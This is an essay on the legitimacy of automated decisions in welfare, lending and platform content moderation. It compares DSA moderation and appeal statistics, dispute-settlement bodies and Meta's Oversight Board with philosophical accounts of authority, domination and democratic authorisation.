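TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. A figure for all platforms is harder to get. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contains 3.8 billion statements of reasons from the last six months and classes 43% of the decisions as fully automated. But Google Shopping files the large majority of these statements, nearly all about product listings, according to Maynard, who analyses the data, so the 43% is a poor measure of automation in decisions about speech.

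Platforms often reverse their moderation decisions when users complain. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports 165 million internal appeals, 30% of which led to a reversal. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome in the second half of 2025 and a reversal rate of 39.1%. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. Shops also raise the average. The clothing retailer SHEIN, for example, reversed 93.5%.

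None of these figures is an error rate, for the same reason that the tribunals' 60% isn't one for benefits. A low reversal rate could mean either that YouTube makes few mistakes or that it rarely admits them. In the same six months, YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users for making plainly unfounded complaints.

TikTok's figures are hard to reconcile. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". If that rate applied to all of its roughly 105 million automated removals in the EU, about 2.5 million were wrong. Yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. Part of the gap may come from complaints about suspended accounts or about reports that TikTok had rejected. People outside TikTok should not put much weight on the 97.6% without knowing who confirmed the decisions and how.

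### Advice from outside the platform

Very few disputes leave the platform. Maynard counts 14,989 that went to out-of-court bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. The bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the cases they decided, but the way they decide cases makes this figure weaker evidence against the platform than it appears.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the work of one such body, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other platforms. It made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform hadn't supplied the post or other material in dispute, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Those rulings show only that the platform didn't cooperate. The cases that the centre could examine are more informative:

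| What the user disputed | Cases examined | Platform was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the user's own post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A post that the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

These figures aren't error rates either, but the platforms wrongly removed some content and wrongly left other content up. Making a filter stricter or laxer would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. The centre mainly checks whether a platform followed its own policies. That focus fits the work because, by the Commission's count, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than removing material reported as illegal.

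The centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as the rules required. The centre sided with the photographer, and Meta, which owns Facebook, restored the picture in March. Restoring a photograph months later is a decent result, but the same delay would make it useless to restore a video about that week's protest.

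Meta often doesn't follow the recommendations of dispute settlement bodies. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a Berlin settlement body where two of them work. TikTok's handling of a post ended up matching the body's recommendation in almost 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. The law is the same for both companies, so the difference must come largely from how willing they are to cooperate. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission has also made a preliminary finding that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions breaks the DSA.

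Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, argues that non-binding decisions still matter because they expose patterns that regulators can act on. The Appeals Centre, which Hughes runs, received more than 1,000 disputes from three campaign groups about posts that platforms had left up, and it ruled against the platforms in 68% of those it could review. Hughes has an interest in presenting the centre's work as important, but he concedes that the vast majority of the offending posts are still online.

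### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has given its Oversight Board, an outside body that began work in 2020, the power to order the company to restore a post or take one down, which the European bodies cannot do. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists three kinds of ruling, all binding: full reviews, short reviews for cases where Meta has already reversed its decision, and expedited reviews for emergencies.

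In 2023 users sent Meta's Oversight Board roughly 400,000 appeals, and it published about 50 decisions, or one for every 8,000 appeals. An appeal is therefore very unlikely to lead to a decision. The Board's decisions are legally binding on Meta, but by the time it issues one, the post has already been up or down for weeks or months.

The Board also advises Meta on its rules, but Meta can refuse the advice. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), the Board has made more than 300 recommendations since January 2021, and Meta has implemented or made progress on 74% of them. The Board asks for proof before it counts a recommendation as implemented, which makes the figure more credible, although "progress" could include long delays. In Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) reports that the company had answered 326 recommendations by December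 2025.

The Board's advice probably does more good than its orders. An order settles one dispute, much as an Australian tribunal's ruling cancelled one person's robodebt, whereas a changed rule applies to billions of users. But the Board's orders bind Meta on only a few posts. Meta chooses which recommended rule changes to adopt, so the Board can only influence how the rest are decided.

### When removal comes too late

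The argument so far favours publishing first and arguing later, but some posts do their damage before anyone can review them. If a former partner posts Ruth's home address or intimate pictures of her, taking the post down on Monday won't make people forget what they saw. Wrongly blocking a post and wrongly allowing one can therefore both do permanent harm, whereas in welfare it is mainly the agency's mistake that can't be undone.

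In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. By Facebook's account, about 4,000 people saw the video before the company took it down. In the next 24 hours users tried to upload it about 1.5 million more times, and Facebook's software stopped 1.2 million of those copies before they appeared.

This is a strong case for a publication check. Facebook already had the video and had decided to ban it, so the software only had to recognise a copy, which is close to what the CJEU allows for copyright. But the check couldn't have stopped the original broadcast, because there was nothing to compare it with. About 300,000 copies also got through, some altered. And matching can't distinguish a upload by a supporter of the gunman from a journalist's report about him that includes ten seconds of the video.

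For new material, a platform could limit how many views a post gets before review instead of deciding whether it may appear. Suppose a video has 100 views and the number doubles every ten minutes, reaching 409,600 after two hours. If the platform stopped showing doubtful videos to new people at 1,000 views until a reviewer had checked them, a video removed after two hours would have had 1,000 views instead. Most posts never reach 1,000 views, so reviewers would have far fewer to check than if they had to approve every doubtful upload.

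The cap works like a stock exchange's trading halt, and Ruth would lose much less from it than from a block. Her video would reach 1,000 people on Thursday night and could reach everyone else after the review. But a thousand people could get around the cap by each spreading a separate copy. The cap also wouldn't help much against a post that reveals her address, where ten viewers may be too many. It seems right to block that kind of post before review and accept that the filter will sometimes block a harmless one.

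### Making the platform wait

The law sometimes imposes a removal check. Under Germany's 2021 version of the copyright rules, a site must generally presume that an upload is lawful if it contains less than half of somebody else's work, combines it with other material, and uses no more than 15 seconds of film. A program can measure the length of a clip even though it can't recognise criticism. The upload normally stays online until the site has dealt with the owner's complaint, so if Ruth's clip of the minister lasts 12 seconds, her video stays up over the weekend.

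News organisations have a broader protection. Since August 2025, the EU's Media Freedom Act has required the largest platforms to give recognised media companies reasons, and normally 24 hours to reply, before restricting their work under the platform's own terms. The platform still makes the final decision. Ruth isn't a media company, so a platform could remove her video before she knew anyone had objected.

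Extending this to everybody would be expensive and sometimes dangerous. TikTok's automated systems remove about 540,000 items a day in the EU. Even if each review took only one minute, TikTok would need 1,500 people reviewing for six hours every day. Scams and threats would also stay up until somebody reached them.

A narrower check on removals could focus on rules that a platform applies badly. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 65% of the removals it examined under platforms' rules on restricted goods, such as drugs and weapons. That was only 100 cases, and users had chosen them, so an outside body would first want a random sample. If that sample also showed that a large share of the removals were wrong, the body could require a person to approve further removals under that rule until the platform had fixed its software. No settlement body now has the legal power to require this.

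## What makes an automated allocation legitimate

The EU could pass a law giving a settlement body the power to delay removals, or Meta could grant that power by contract, which is how it empowered its Oversight Board. The same posts might stay up either way, but the body's claim to decide would differ. The philosopher Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, judges that the Oversight Board uses its power acceptably but lacks the authority to hold it.

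The legitimacy of an automated allocation depends on whether anyone had the right to leave the decision to a computer. Suspending Ruth Hale's benefit could be correct and still illegitimate if nobody had that right. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about where the right comes from, and therefore about whether it depends on somebody outside the system being able to stop a wrong decision in time.

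### Authority that rests on expertise

Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, note that the Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, yet agencies make many binding rules. The usual justification is that the world is too complicated for a legislature to manage in detail, while agencies have experts who can respond when conditions change. They argue that an agency loses this justification when it hands its judgment to software it doesn't understand. Congress could then hire the software company itself and would have "no need for a middle person".

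In 2016 Arkansas's human services department replaced nurses' home visits with a program that decided how much care disabled people would get. The program cut the care of an amputee because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they didn't know how it worked and often lacked the expertise to find the errors claimants had found. A federal court ordered the department to stop using it.

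Calo and Citron accept that cases like this come from lawsuits, so the cases may be the worst examples or just the ones someone discovered. Calo and Citron want agencies to adopt technology only where it adds to officials' knowledge and ability to respond. They don't want to abolish agencies or ban software.

On this account, legitimacy doesn't require an outside check in real time. If the staff of Ruth's agency understood their model, could explain it and could correct it, the agency would keep its authority without such a check. An outside check might even weaken that authority. Calo and Citron complain that officials who have put their rules into software can no longer use discretion, and an official also loses some discretion when an outside office blocks a suspension. That loss seems justified if Ruth wanted to cut people off without notice, but the account doesn't explain why.

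It also explains little about banks. A bank is entitled to refuse loans because the money is its own to lend, and no legislature gave it that power in return for expertise.

### The right to decide and deciding well

Stone and Mittelstadt think Calo and Citron are answering a different question. A woman who is excellent with money would manage her wasteful friend's savings carefully and for his benefit, but this doesn't entitle her to manage them. Similarly, an agency could understand its model perfectly and still have no right to use it on Ruth.

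They apply this to private companies too, but with limits. A lender that may already set the terms of its loans doesn't necessarily need new permission because it uses a computer. It does need new permission when automation changes that power or hands part of it to someone else. If a contractor's engineers had chosen Ruth's threshold of 0.80, they would have been making welfare policy, and someone would have to explain why they were allowed to.

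Consent usually can't make an automated allocation legitimate, because it requires information and a reasonable alternative, and Ruth has neither. It also works worst for poor people, who have the fewest alternatives. Another possibility is public reason, which means justifying power with reasons that no reasonable person would reject. This may work for basic rights, but reasonable people will always disagree about how many honest claimants an agency may cut off to catch one cheat.

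Stone and Mittelstadt find democratic authorisation the most promising source of legitimacy. Under it, citizens have equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Voters needn't choose a scoring system's thresholds. Parliaments already license insurers without setting anyone's premium, and could license scoring systems in the same way. No real democracy gives everyone equal influence, so legitimacy on this view comes in degrees. Citizens must also be able to contest decisions and replace their representatives, though neither has to happen in real time.

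### Explanations owed to everybody

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that power has to pass three tests: what it is for, how its holders use it, and who they are. Lazar uses "legitimacy" only for the second test and calls the third "proper authority", which is roughly what Stone and Mittelstadt mean by "legitimacy".

His standards for how people use power apply before, during and after its use. Beforehand, the law should limit power to what its purpose requires. Officials using it should follow clear rules that everyone can know in advance. Afterwards, people must be able to challenge those officials and ultimately remove them. A reasonably competent citizen must also be able to find out whether these standards are being met.

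Lazar illustrates this last requirement with the example of a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of it. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. He can't prove that he was appointed, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority. A gate with secret rules would have a similar problem, because even if it blocked every unlawful suspension, nobody outside could tell whose rules it was applying.

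The powerful owe these explanations mainly to the whole political community, and can often meet this duty by explaining the system rather than each decision. The letter telling Ruth about her card debt would therefore matter less than a public account of how the bank scores people and who chose the rules. That priority is sensible because a public account would have to include the list of neighbourhoods, which the letter left out.

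### Power that someone can use at will

The republican account is named after an old tradition of thinking about freedom, not the American party. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow. Freedom, in Pettit's words, requires "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little or no consequence.

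This comes close to requiring oversight that binds. As long as HMRC's managers could move the payroll check whenever they liked, families depended on their goodwill, even during the pilot, when the check worked. But the words "with impunity" leave some room for late oversight, because a manager who knows he will lose his job over an unlawful suspension isn't acting with impunity. The threat has to be reliable, and the person it protects has to be able to get by until someone carries it out.

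Automation can help make an allocation legitimate. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, point out that a program has no will of its own and no bad moods, so nobody has to flatter it. They contrast it with a police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Even if citizens adopted that standard democratically and can challenge its use, they are still partly at the officer's mercy.

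But a program can also pass on its owner's will. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of a bank whose customers had no say in its lending algorithm and can't contest the results. They argue that to reduce domination, people's representatives should authorise the system, people should be able to contest its decisions, and it should use only factors everyone can accept. For this reason, Hamilton, who sees social media algorithms as a threat to freedom, thinks the two arguments are compatible.

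Lazar rejects the republican ideal because he thinks it is impossible to remove every possibility of interference and undesirable to try. He would reduce the risk of wrongful interference instead. The two views often recommend the same safeguards, but they differ when an operator is powerful and well behaved.

### Newer accounts that ask for more

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that the structures sustaining legitimacy must work in real time. Governments used to renew their authority at intervals, through elections and periodic reviews. Software keeps changing the decisions in between, so a parliament that examines it once a session sees only how it decided in the past.

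Engin and colleagues go further for decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. They require a human with authority to take part in making these decisions. A second AI system checking the first wouldn't be enough, because neither can bear responsibility. They accept that software may be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect, but they want somebody who can answer for the result.

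Ruth's suspension probably belongs in this class, since an eviction is hard to undo. A program that counts days could then block her suspension but could never make it legitimate. The argument shows why a person must answer for the decision, but it is less clear why that person must take part in making it, when a minister could answer for the rules. Engin and colleagues reply that people who write rules haven't decided the cases they didn't foresee. That is convincing in the case of a claimant who spends her notice period in hospital, but not in the case of one who never got a notice.

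Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object that under American law people can invoke their rights only after they have been harmed. Drawing on early Protestant political thought, they argue that the legitimacy of algorithmic power must come from the people it governs rather than from procedural safeguards. Those people must authorise it through their own institutions and be able to refuse it. A tenants' council, for instance, could reject a scoring tool before it was used.

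Such a refusal would bind earlier than any gate and cover the whole system. It would be harder to justify in welfare, where a town that refused all fraud checks would be spending other towns' money. A council could also approve a tool that a minority of its tenants hated. Mei and Broyde would therefore give individuals a right to resist systems that impose contested moral views on them. People could use this right when there was a credible threat of interference, before any harm occurred.

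### Rules that nobody can break

Most of these accounts treat enforcement as a good thing that may come too late. Some legal scholars think law is legitimate partly because it is slow.

COHUBICOL's *computational legalism*, a post by the legal scholar Laurence Diver for a research project on law and computing, explains that there is a gap between a written law's text and its effects, in which people can interpret the law, argue about it or disobey it. Software removes this gap because the code that states a rule also enforces it. For example, an ambulance driver can choose to drive past a sign banning cars from a park, but a concrete bollard would block the ambulance.

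Diver, drawing on work by Mireille Hildebrandt, adds that people may not know they are following a rule. The software, usually written by a private company, works instantly, is hard to inspect and tends to stay in place once installed. Roger Brownsword, another legal scholar, calls this kind of control "technological management". It makes an act impossible instead of forbidding it, and he worries that people then lose the chance to do the right thing because it is right.

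Diver counts "delay, flexible interpretation, and ex post remediation", features of courts that engineers dislike, among the characteristics that keep power in check. COHUBICOL's *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity* makes the historical argument that people can contest written law because it needs interpretation. The law then has to avoid both applying rules rigidly and deciding each case arbitrarily, and it manages this only when other institutions are strong enough to push back.

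Suppose a law stops benefit payments to anyone who spends more than 28 days abroad, and Ruth stays for 30 because her mother is dying. A clerk might overlook the two days. A judge might interpret the law generously, and if enough of these cases reached the courts, Parliament might change it. A program linked to flight records would stop her money on day 29 without any official having to decide whether that was decent.

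This is a serious objection to unbreakable rules for claimants, but it is much weaker against unbreakable rules for agencies, because the case for leaving room to disobey applies to people who live under power and not to those who hold it. Ruth loses no freedom if her agency can't suspend her without notice.

An agency sometimes needs to break a good rule, though. Suppose an impostor has changed the bank details on Ruth's claim and is about to receive her money. Stopping the payment at once would protect her, but a gate that requires notice first would let the payment go through to him.

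A gate can allow for this. An outside duty officer could lift the block for 48 hours if she recorded her reasons and told Ruth. The agency shouldn't hold that power itself, because it may start calling every suspension urgent. Ruth could also appeal and keep her money while she waited. A legislature could write the rule in public and make it expire after five years unless members voted to renew it. Expiry would partly address another worry of Engin and colleagues, who argue that a decision isn't fully legitimate if it locks in a technical system that later generations can't reverse.

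These arrangements need people to be able to change the system. Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab argue in *Legality, Legitimacy, and Instrumental Possibility in Human and Computational Governance* that legality and legitimacy both depend on whether people can reach and control the points where a system can be changed. In many public bodies, front-office staff can see that the system is mishandling a case but can't alter it, while the people who design it never hear about the problem. A right to an exception is of little use to Ruth if the duty officer has to ask a contractor to update the software before granting it.

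No exception process can fully replace disobedience, because somebody has to foresee the need for one. People often find out that a rule is bad when somebody breaks it and nothing terrible happens. People have long opposed prior restraint for a similar reason.

### A perfect private rule and a late public one

The accounts are easiest to compare on a single case. Imagine two countries whose welfare agencies each suspend 10,000 people a year.

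In the first case, the agency's managers decide by themselves that nobody should lose a benefit without 28 days' notice. They tell no one about the rule and install a gate that enforces it perfectly. In the second, parliament debates the same rule and makes it law, but there is no gate. The agency breaks the law in 5% of cases, and a tribunal restores the money 37 weeks later.

| What legitimacy depends on | Operator's own rule, never broken | Public rule, enforced late |
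|---|---|---|
| Officials' expertise | Passes if officials understand the gate and can revise it | Passes if officials understand their system and can correct it |
| Democratic authorisation | Fails, unless a law already lets the agency set notice periods | Passes, as far as citizens have equal influence |
| Public explanation and proper authority | Fails, and publishing the rule would solve only part of the problem | Has authority, but falls short while the agency keeps breaking the law |
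| Freedom from domination | Fails, because managers can drop the rule | Depends on what breaking the law costs the agency |
| Oversight in real time | Has the ability to govern but no legitimacy | Has legitimacy but too little ability |
| A community's power to refuse | Fails | Passes only if people could have refused the system |
| Room to interpret and contest | Leaves very little | Leaves the most |

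Engin and colleagues call the two failures in the fifth row "authoritarian efficiency" and "institutional impotence". The expertise account is the only one in which it doesn't matter who wrote the rule. That counts against it, because the managers in the first country could change the rule at any time, and the gate would enforce the new one just as perfectly.

Ruth might still prefer the first country this year, since she would be certain to get her notice. Whether she should prefer it for longer depends on how likely the managers are to drop the rule. If the chance is *q* each year and they never bring the rule back, the chance that it has gone by year *n* is

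1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 2%, the first country can expect about 10,400 suspensions without notice over ten years, while the second has 5,000. If *q* is 0.5%, the first country can expect about 2,700. Someone who cares about the risk of interference, as Lazar does, could favour either country on that count, depending on *q*, though Lazar would still object to the managers' lack of authority. A republican would say Ruth is dominated at both values of *q*. The 0.5% value looks optimistic, given how soon HMRC moved its payroll check.

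### When the answer changes

If Ruth could easily take her business elsewhere, the operator's own rule would seem much more legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt think consent can provide legitimacy when people can reasonably do without the goods or services. A shop, for example, can strictly enforce its own returns policy without a parliament's approval.

Leaving is harder than it looks when companies share a system. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same person is

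0.1⁵ = 0.001%

If all five rely on the same score from the same bureau, it is 10%, and she gains nothing by trying the others. Lazar doubts that competition will excuse the big platforms either, because people need to use the ones everyone else uses. He also warns that decisions with small stakes for each person can add up to enormous power.

Late enforcement is good enough when money can repair the harm and the victim can wait for it. When she can't wait, late enforcement leaves the agency more or less free to withhold notice for 37 weeks, even though the public rule promises it to her. Sparks and Jayaram observe that a first decision has consequences even if somebody later reverses it. The republican account therefore requires something that binds before the decision takes effect, at least for people who can neither leave nor wait. Lazar's account probably does too, since a limit does little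 to restrain the agency's power over Ruth if the agency can ignore it until her rent is overdue.

Binding oversight isn't necessarily legitimate, because it also matters who holds the authority. Sawaf's judgment layer would enforce rules written by governments, which is reassuring when the rules govern benefits but alarming when they govern speech. Lazar cautions that giving all this new power to the state may not make it more legitimate. A law that requires platforms to give reasons and wait before removing a post seems safer than one that specifies which posts they must remove.

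"The public" may also mean more than one public. Engin and colleagues note that Scotland and Wales run their own health services, while the UK Parliament sets the rules for data protection and medical devices. A parliament can therefore authorise an AI system for a service that another elected body is responsible for.

Elected bodies can remove binding checks as well as create them. Michigan's unemployment agency once needed a court order to seize a claimant's wages, tax refunds or bank funds. As Calo and Citron recount, the state legislature abolished that requirement in 2011, and the agency's automated system began operating two years later. In the system's first year, income from fraud penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million. When the agency eventually reviewed its fraud findings, it reversed 64% of them.

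If democratic authorisation is what makes an allocation legitimate, it is hard to explain what was wrong with abolishing the court-order requirement, since elected representatives abolished it. On the republican account, the wrong was that claimants lost their chance to contest a seizure before it happened. Michigan's experience is a good reason to protect some checks from repeal by an ordinary majority, as the American Supreme Court did for welfare hearings in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. But judges would then decide which checks to protect, and they may decide against claimants, as they did in *Mathews v. Eldridge*.
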